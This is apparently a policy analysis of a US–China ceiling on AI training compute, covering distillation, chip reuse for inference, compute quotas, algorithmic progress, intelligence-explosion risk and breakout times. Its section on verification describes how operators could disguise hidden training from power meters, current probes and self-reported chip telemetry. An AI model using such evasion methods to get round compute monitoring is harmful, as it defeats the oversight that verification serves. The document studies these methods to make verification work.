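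If a ceiling of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had kept American models at the level of Grok 4, then on these figures China would have matched them within seven months, using only a small fraction of the compute it was allowed per run. In practice American models would keep improving, because developers could train new models of the same size with better methods.

### What distillation and copying contribute

If Chinese progress depends on the American frontier, slowing that frontier slows both countries. mtslive's *America First* takes this reasoning furthest, suggesting that the United States might slow AI worldwide by slowing its own companies, without a treaty. The newsletter describes this as speculation and calls for a statistic that nobody yet publishes, the share of each foreign model's ability that comes from American models.

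Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to an answer. It describes three ways for a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the rival's methods, and distilling the rival's models. Copying and distillation mainly help a developer catch up, but only invention gives it a real chance of getting ahead.

Some distillation almost certainly happens. The Korea Times reports that on September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

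DeepSeek's smaller models give some idea of how much distillation can do. DeepSeek trained them on the outputs of R1, its large reasoning model, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
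| Middle student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model of about the same size as its teacher nearly matches it. A much smaller student still does well at mathematics but loses most of the teacher's ability in science, so a result on one benchmark can make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI considered this alongside other cases, including Olmo 3, an open model whose training process included distillation and which beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data. It concluded, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs by several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

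Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But models develop much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and learn from the results. A Chinese developer has to build those tasks and pay for the compute itself.

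Copying methods is harder to measure. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the o1 figure is speculative. Knowing that a method works saves a follower many failed experiments, but the follower still has to get it working. MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves.

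Chinese developers also invent their own methods. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against each other. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) adds a Moonshot design for texts of up to a million tokens and DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts and has been adopted by Z.ai. Chan testified at a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where he said that distillation is a serious problem but does not fully explain Chinese progress. According to mtslive, several Chinese techniques have become central to American models.

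Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, goes further and argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3. It infers this from the model's quality, which is weak evidence because heavy distillation could also produce a strong model. scaling01 found that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index from about August to October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain that, but so could the fact that it's easier to follow than to lead, or luck among the two Chinese developers with the fastest growth.

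Late 2026 may provide a better test, because American companies are making distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, the most useful part to train on. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap, now three to six months, could grow to about nine. But Chinese developers also lost access to many rented chips at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for that reason. A wider gap in 2027 would therefore show that the two measures had worked together, but not how much each had contributed.

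Even if distillation matters a great deal, depending on it would do less to prevent China from catching up than the AI Futures Project's reasoning suggests. If American developers stopped at a ceiling, Chinese developers could go on distilling the best existing American models for as long as access was sold. Chinese developers would lose the chance to distil the next model, which would have been better than anything at the ceiling. A follower that depends on distillation would therefore approach the American level fairly quickly, close the remaining gap more slowly, and find it hardest to go beyond. To slow the initial approach, American companies would have to withhold their best models from Chinese users, or from the public altogether.

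A ceiling would also make stealing a model more valuable, because the model would stay near the top for much longer than in a race, where it would be out of date within months. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from having security that could keep out a determined government. It concludes that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing, because a race might produce very powerful models just in time for China to steal them. But if the security comes late, a single theft could end the American lead at once, and the ceiling would stop American companies from rebuilding it with a larger model.

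### Drawing level and going ahead

A ceiling that both countries obey would let China match the largest American training run but not exceed it, whereas if the United States halted alone, China could keep going after it caught up. On the AI Futures Project's figures, China would catch up a year after an American halt. If it continued at the same unaided speed, after another year it would be four to eight months ahead, which is as large as the American lead today. Its progress might be slower by then, because it would have no better American model to learn from. Under a shared ceiling, China would gain no advantage in model size during that second year, though either country could still pull ahead by finding better methods.

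The AI Futures Project accepts that a halt by one country would be short. It thinks the United States could gain a year or so, and could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. An international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. Pause AI, the campaign group that the newsletter treats as the most extreme, wants an enforced treaty that China also signs. The warning that China would win is a good argument against an indefinite American halt, but few people propose one. The accurate objection to a shared ceiling is that China would draw level with the United States.

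Many Americans would consider even a draw bad. President Trump rejected a call to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and on that view a draw is a failure to win. The call came from Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and a ceiling that China obeyed would come close to meeting that demand. But Amodei also wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", in a passage that Qian quotes, and a shared ceiling would work against that. In *2028*, Anthropic likewise says that democracies must lead, and asks the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

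Part of the objection concerns China's strengths outside frontier models. Qian describes a common belief in Washington that the United States is good at frontier AI while China is good at putting technology to use, so if the United States lost its frontier advantage, China's other strengths would decide the contest. Those strengths are real. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of an AI Futures Project scenario, lists electric cars, batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity among the fields where China leads.

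Qian replies that many of these advantages have little to do with frontier AI and would not matter much during a slowdown. Abundant electricity, for instance, can't replace missing chips. The United States also has more chips, so it could run several times as many copies of an equally good model, which scaling01 expects would matter in an all-out race or a war. Still, if China's models caught up, the United States would lose the time a lead gives it to respond if China breaks the agreement.

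China's interest in a ceiling depends on what its leaders expect to happen without one. The critique doubts that they would accept intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind, because China is a rising, confident power that may not expect to fall behind. One of the scenario's authors replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, but conceded that if China were catching up, the United States would want one more than China would.

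Projections disagree about whether Chinese models will overtake American ones. scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index showed Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027. Mozilla's figures point to a similar date, since the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which would close the gap in about a year. A Chinese leader who trusted these projections would see accepting a ceiling as giving up a win. But the trend lines never cross on Epoch's index, which takes the difficulty of each test into account.

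The evidence since July favours Epoch's index. Kimi K3 lost its high ranking within two months, and American models and rented chips have become harder to access. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and it could grow if American companies use their larger stock of chips to have more AI systems do AI research. China therefore looks more likely to catch up under a ceiling than in a race, provided the ceiling is low enough for its largest clusters to reach.

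## Whether chips can move from training to inference

Nearly all the chips that train large AI models can also run them, so a training ceiling would leave few chips idle. Their owners would use them for inference unless the agreement also limited inference, which most drafts don't. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, limits training but keeps today's AI applications available. Moving chips from inference to training is harder, because training needs fast connections between thousands of chips, and a data centre can run models well without those connections.

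### What the hardware allows

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on the same three families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Its IPO filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Training and inference load a chip differently. In inference, the chip first reads the whole prompt at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. Arithmetic speed limits the reading, while memory bandwidth limits the writing (Kimpson 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). To write one token with a model of 37 billion parameters, each stored as one byte, the chip has to fetch all 37 gigabytes from memory. An H100 can fetch about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it writes about 90 tokens a second. At two operations per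 parameter, that uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. If the chip serves a hundred users together, it can use each fetch for all of them, and the figure rises to about a third, or somewhat less because each user's text also takes up memory.

A chip that moves from training to inference therefore wastes some of its arithmetic speed. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference.

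Moving chips from training to inference also wastes some of the network's capacity. After each training step, the chips have to combine their updates to the model, and a full set of updates for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters is about a terabyte. A token of text, which is what inference produces, is only a few bytes. The chips that hold one copy of a model still exchange data quickly among themselves during inference, but separate copies hardly need to communicate.

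No leading AI chip seems to be physically limited to inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the things that still need development. But some chips, such as the H20s that China bought, suit inference much better than training. A ceiling would also make little difference to China's domestic chips, since developers rarely use them to pretrain large models.

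Newer chips have improved more at inference than their gains in arithmetic speed suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Export controls keep most of the newest chips out of China, so the American advantage in running agents could be larger than the seven-to-one ratio in H100-equivalents, although China's H20s reduce that advantage.

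### How many chips a ceiling would release

A limit on the size of a single training run frees only the chips that AI companies would have used for larger runs, and those are a small part of the chips they use. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs |
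|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating data, basic research and models the companies never released. The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

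According to Anthropic's filing, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and up to 7% went to free access. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that leading companies would shift compute away from outside customers and pretraining, towards post-training, data generation and internal use.

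If Anthropic spends 10–23% of its research compute on final runs, as the other three did, those runs take about 6–15% of its total compute. Using all of that to serve customers would increase its serving capacity by a quarter to a half. Moving all its research compute to serving would more than triple that capacity, but a ceiling wouldn't require this, because experiments below the limit would still be legal. A company that could no longer train larger models might run more experiments to get the most out of each permitted run.

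Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10–15%. On these figures, a ceiling would free at most about 7% of the world's AI compute, so little of the US advantage in inference would come from the ceiling.

### What more inference is worth

RAND compares AI systems to remote colleagues whom nobody has met in person. How many an economy can employ depends on its compute, so if the United States had ten times China's compute, it could employ ten times as many in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. RAND expects this advantage to compound, because higher productivity funds further growth. It also thinks the country with more compute can gain influence by supplying AI services to the rest of the world.

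Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Splitting these agents by each country's share of compute since 2022 gives the United States (72%) between 24 million and 123 million, and China (10%) between 3 million and 17 million.

But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models. The choice of model can therefore change the number of agents by more than the seven-to-one difference in chips. China could run as many agents as the United States if it accepted less capable ones. RAND's proportional estimate works best when both countries run equally demanding models, and a ceiling would push them towards doing so.

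Extra inference would also bring in money. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and $2.4 billion in serving costs in the first half of 2026, and according to its filing, customer demand exceeded the available compute. An American company that moved chips out of training would probably find buyers at first. If every company did so at once, prices would fall, and users would benefit more than developers.

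Astral Codex Ten disagrees with RAND about which country is better placed to use AI. It divides the contest into chips, models and applications, and expects China to do best in applications because it is ahead in most advanced manufacturing and its government can override worries about lost jobs. In this account, which rests mostly on private conversations, China plans to spend ten years catching up in chips. Meanwhile, it would accept models that are one or two years behind and put those models into robots, drones, factories and missile targeting sooner than the United States does.

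According to both sources, deployment will decide the contest, but they disagree about what limits it. RAND says it is chips, while Astral Codex Ten stresses factories and a government willing to push AI adoption. Neither gives figures for how widely industry in either country uses AI. RAND's argument is stronger for office work and research, where another copy of a model can start work as soon as there is a chip to run it. In manufacturing, the copy also needs a machine to control, and China has more of these machines. Robots and drones can often run small models on their own cheap chips, so a shortage of large data centres would limit their use less.

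Astral Codex Ten points out that being good at applications would matter little if American models became far more capable than people before China's did. A working ceiling would prevent this for as long as it lasted, and in this respect it would favour the Chinese strategy.

### Longer reasoning from the same model

Two countries with identical models could get different results, because a model usually does better with more compute per task, an effect called inference scaling. It can use the extra compute to write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or to make many attempts and choose the best. Neither changes the model's parameters, so this compute doesn't count toward a training ceiling.

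Some of the clearest measurements of how inference compute affects performance come from OpenAI's first reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a separate scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. That December, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at a lower compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

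The gains from each doubling of compute are small. Going from one attempt to 64, which is six doublings, added 9 percentage points, or 1.5 per doubling. The o3 result works out at about 1.6. A country with seven times as much compute can double the compute it uses on every task 2.8 times, which would add four or five points at these rates. That could be more valuable than it sounds, since a model that improves from 83% to 93% makes less than half as many mistakes. However, both results are old and come from tests that the models had nearly mastered, and the gain could be much larger or smaller on long practical tasks.

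For a fixed amount of inference compute F,

**F = n × c**

where n is the number of tasks and c is the compute spent on each. With seven times the compute, a country can do seven times as many tasks equally well, or the same number with seven times the reasoning. The country with fewer chips can still make c very large by keeping n small. It could give a few important military or scientific problems as much reasoning as its rival would. It would fall behind in work that needs a great deal of reasoning in many places at once, such as checking all of a country's software for security flaws.

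AI research is also work of this kind. If models do much of the research, the country that can run more of them will probably find better training methods sooner, and its next model under the same ceiling will be better. Experiments already improve models in this way. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

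### Where training and inference overlap

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which have been described so far as separate activities. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer changes the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The developer then repeats the process with the updated model.

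When a developer trains a model on its own output, the share of the work that goes to writing that output depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every token the model writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the chips reach 25% of peak speed when training and 5% when writing, in line with Denain and Wu's assumptions, writing takes about 63% of the chip time. If the developer also discards three out of four attempts, writing takes 57% of the operations and 87% of the chip time.

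An agreement that counted only the updates would therefore miss more than half of the computation in the second case. The attempts are also only text, so a developer could produce them in another building or country and send them to the training cluster. If the attempts don't count towards the ceiling, the country with more chips can produce more of them, try harder tasks and keep only the best results.

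Inference can also supply data for later training. The AI Futures Project warns that during a complete pause, companies might run their existing models to build up data, then train on it once the pause ended. They could also use records of what the models had done for customers. A developer with more users would collect more of these records, so free inference could help American companies prepare better models even while they were barred from training.

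*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking how a country divides its compute between training and inference cannot rule out secret development, because the totals show so little about what the chips did. Aguirre's rule on distilled models deals with part of the problem. A similar rule could count all the inference used to produce a training set, but inspectors would then need to know where the data came from.

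### Reserving chips for customers

The AI Futures Project has proposed that American AI companies be required to devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to inference for outside customers. Another 25% would go to safety research that they would have to publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes the published research would improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would. Raising the minimum for customers to 100% would amount to a pause in frontier training.

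The customers have to be outsiders because otherwise a company could have its models do AI research and call it inference. An outside firm could still generate training data and sell it back, so the proposal also bans companies from buying AI-generated data, training on customer data, or using any other records they keep when serving customers.

The rule would greatly change how these companies use their compute. Anthropic used at most 34% of its compute to serve customers, including free users, in the first half of 2026, so it would have to at least double that share. It used the other 66% or more for training, research and internal use. That share would have to fall to 30%, with most of the 30% going to published safety work.

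The AI Futures Project would enforce this with auditors who had the same access as trusted employees. It suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if penalties were harsh. It expects that enforcement between two governments would require more, including equipment that monitors traffic between chips. If nobody had prepared, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a while.

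A treaty that required each country to use a fixed percentage of its chips to serve customers would preserve the American advantage. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents and China had 1 million, a 70% requirement would leave them 3 million and 300,000 for research. Both would do much less research, but the ratio would still be ten to one, and the United States would have 7 million chips to sell services from.

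Chinese developers might also find the quota harder to fill, because many of them let anyone download their models. When a foreign company runs one of these models on its own chips, the Chinese developer does no inference for it. The two governments would also have to decide whether a ministry or an army counts as an outside customer. If it does, a country could meet the quota with military work.

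### How inspectors could tell them apart

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, including cameras, inspections for hidden rooms, and measurements such as power draw that could show whether chips are developing AI or running it. Power draw helps because chips in training calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because it handles requests as they arrive.

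In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single power meter could detect training in a whole data centre. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training within five minutes when the operator wasn't hiding it, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model.

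Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Training stood out mainly at the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, so it needs no extra equipment. But the operator's own software reports these readings, so the operator could fake them.

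Kimpson tried a different approach, using a monitor that recorded the permitted work on an H200 and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. But inspectors have to make the recording on the operator's chip. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

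| Method | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% detected | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |
| Current probe on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| The chip's own readings (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) | 98% accuracy | 43% |
| Comparison with recorded work (Kimpson) | At least 99.9% detected | Fails silently if the recording contains training |

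The hardest case for both the probe and the chip's own readings was training that changes only a small set of added parameters, interleaved with ordinary inference. Disguises like this slowed training by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, which hurts a country with few chips more. In the earlier example with two fleets, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP took the smaller fleet 29 days and the larger one 3. With the extra compute that Kimpson and colleagues found necessary, the same run would take the smaller fleet 56 to 106 days and the larger one at most 11.

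These results are promising, but the tests were very small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The single-chip experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp also left out reinforcement learning. A chip used only to generate attempts for reinforcement learning would be running inference, so it would look like any other inference chip.

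A more direct method is to make training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the changes that training makes to a large model. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference, and the company Amodo has built a prototype limiter.

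*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers limits as low as 100 kilobits a second achievable with a year of preparation. At that speed, a terabyte of changes would take two and a half years to send. Even a training method that needed a hundredth of the usual communication would average nine days per step. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are text, so they would be easy to send out. But the developer would then have to send the updated model back in, which would be slow unless the update was very small.

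Inspectors could also pick a few of the data centre's answers at random and rerun the same prompts on the same model to check that the chips had done what their owner declared. Scher and Thiergart think this would need a site that both governments trusted, since the checks could expose company secrets and users' conversations.

Opinions differ on how soon such verification could work. The United Nations (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought power measurements would probably be unreliable against a determined state, and that most methods needed years of research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates one to two years for the monitoring in the AI Futures Project's international plan. For now, inspectors could probably spot a large conventional training run in a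 data centre they were allowed into, but they would be much less likely to catch reinforcement learning spread over chips that also serve customers.

### What each country would ask for

The United States would want inference to remain unrestricted. Under a low training ceiling, it would keep its full advantage in chips for uses other than training. In the two-fleet example, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP raises the ratio of remaining capacity from 10:1 to 14:1.

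China would do better with a limit on all AI compute than with one on training alone. If neither country could use more than 2 million H100-equivalents, the country with the larger fleet in the example would have to leave 8 million idle, while the other could carry on as before. A total limit is also simpler to inspect, since inspectors don't have to distinguish training from inference. But China's stock of chips is growing quickly, so it would want the limit set above whatever it planned to build.

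American companies would fight a total limit hard. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in compute deals for Anthropic, which can't cancel most of them unless the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the contract. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips.

Reinforcement learning leaves more room for a bargain. Counting the compute that models use to generate attempts during this training towards the ceiling would reduce the American advantage without restricting services to customers. China would gain in principle, but a strict count would also restrict the post-training that its developers do on domestic chips.

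## What builds up under a ceiling, and how fast a party could leave

Under a ceiling fixed in FLOP, models can still improve through better data and methods. Both countries would also keep adding chips unless the agreement stopped them. Either one could then leave with many more chips and better methods than it had when it signed.

### How far ability can rise under a fixed limit

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. Let C be the size of a run in FLOP and t the number of years since the agreement began. The run's effective compute, meaning what the same result would have taken with the methods available at the start, is

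**E = C × gᵗ**

If g is 3, then after three years a developer that kept to a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP could train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start.

Estimates of g run from below 2 to about 60. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, guesses 10 when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets the highest figure by estimating how little compute a new model needs to match an existing one. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6 when data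 and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into 2.5, relying mainly on how fast the compute needed to run models has fallen.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Effective size of a 10²⁷ run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
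| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining | 2.8 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10 | 10³⁰ |
| MIRI | Matching an existing model | 60 | 2 × 10³² |

The data behind these estimates are thin, because few developers publish how much compute they used. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies that efficiency rises 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, a year. Epoch AI gives this as an example of how badly the method can go wrong. Less extreme results also depend on the analysis. Epoch lists yearly gains of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold from three approaches in a single paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

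MIRI's figure is weak evidence about the best model that fits under a ceiling, because a developer can catch up faster by distilling the model it is chasing. Gundlach's figure is probably too low, because it holds data fixed and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the progress. If g is between 2 and 10, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would allow the equivalent of today's 10²⁸ run after one to just over three years.

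Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that better methods also make a ceiling harder to enforce, because they let smaller clusters train dangerous models. The largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s. A year-long run on that cluster could match Grok 4's effective compute in about seven years if g is 3, or in three and a half if g is 10. Barnett argues that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

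### Whether better methods need big experiments

China can keep pace under a ceiling if researchers can find better methods with a few chips, but the United States will probably find more if the work requires large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked up the original experiments behind 36 pretraining methods used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A researcher limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of the methods. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no training compute, often because they only made existing calculations run faster. Barnett concludes that neither compute caps nor export controls would slow algorithmic progress much.

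The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It counts the published experiments that introduced an idea and leaves out the failures and later tests at larger scale. The compute used to develop new methods has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical new method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on each run would still allow most of this work, because that total is spread across many runs.

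*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a stronger reason to think that scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved little, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The large gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. According to Epoch AI, that gain grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Together with a change in how developers divide compute between data and parameters, it accounts for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

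If that is right, much of the measured algorithmic progress happened because training runs kept growing, and that part would stop once they stopped growing. A ceiling would then slow algorithmic progress as well as scaling. But the largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mostly to better data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some improvements work at any scale, so even strict hardware controls would not end progress.

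The level of the ceiling changes who can test ideas properly. Researchers report that many methods work in small models and fail in large ones, so the useful test is at full size. In the earlier two-fleet example, under a ceiling of 10²⁷, the fleet of 10 million H100-equivalents could run 31 full-size tests in 90 days and the fleet of 1 million could run three. At 10²⁴, they could run 31,000 and 3,100. Few research teams have 3,100 ideas worth testing in three months, so at a low ceiling researchers' skill and access to each other's work would matter more than the number of chips.

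American chips would count for more if AI systems did the research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do research faster, and progress speeds up without any extra chips. Tadepalli models this with a fixed stock of inference chips. In the model, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each task has to get cheaper quickly enough. The second condition compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort, both in logarithms:

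**r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07**

Progress speeds up only if r is above 1. At 1.07, doubling the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments.

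Other work suggests that this omission could decide the result. Using data from four AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that researchers can largely replace compute in one model, but hardly at all in another where experiments have to grow with frontier runs. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that if experiments have to grow, this would probably prevent an explosion, but that it is unclear whether they do. A ceiling would stop frontier runs from growing, so it might remove that obstacle. But a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that dividing research among millions of AI workers and recombining the results could also limit their speed.

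### The "dry tinder" problem

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China hold back software progress from about 2030 but keep building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares those chips to fuel piled up behind a firebreak. If the deal fails, AI systems can take over AI research with far more compute than they would have had if there had been no deal.

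The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the stock of chips grows by a factor K, the explosion therefore speeds up by about

**K^0.7**

In the scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the ceiling collapsed in 2033, the intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast, and a year's progress would take two weeks. If the ceiling collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and a year's progress would take less than a day. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, three years under a ceiling would multiply the number of chips by 18 and the speed by about 7, so a year's progress would take seven weeks.

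These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't produce the result sooner. Another makes a similar point about retraining a model, which takes much longer than having it think up ideas. But a collapse after years of building still seems likely to leave less time to react than one in the first year.

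Even without an intelligence explosion, the first training run after a collapse could be a very large step. Suppose a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP lasts three years while both example fleets grow 2.6-fold a year. In 90 days, the larger fleet could then do a run of more than 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, over 500 times the ceiling, and the smaller fleet could do one more than 50 times the ceiling. If training compute had instead grown fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, developers would have taken almost four years to reach a 500-fold increase, and would have seen how the models in between behaved.

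Unused methods would build up too. In Plan A, companies publish new methods, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that left could adopt all the forbidden ones at once.

### Breakout time

Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP and one country breaks out by starting a run of 10²⁸. The larger fleet in the example needs 29 days and the smaller 290. The other country can answer by starting the same run, and it will finish first only if

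**d + R < B**

where d is the number of days it takes to notice and begin, R the length of its own run, and B the length of the run it is answering. If China broke out, the United States would finish first as long as it reacted within 261 days. If the United States broke out, China would finish second even if it reacted the same day.

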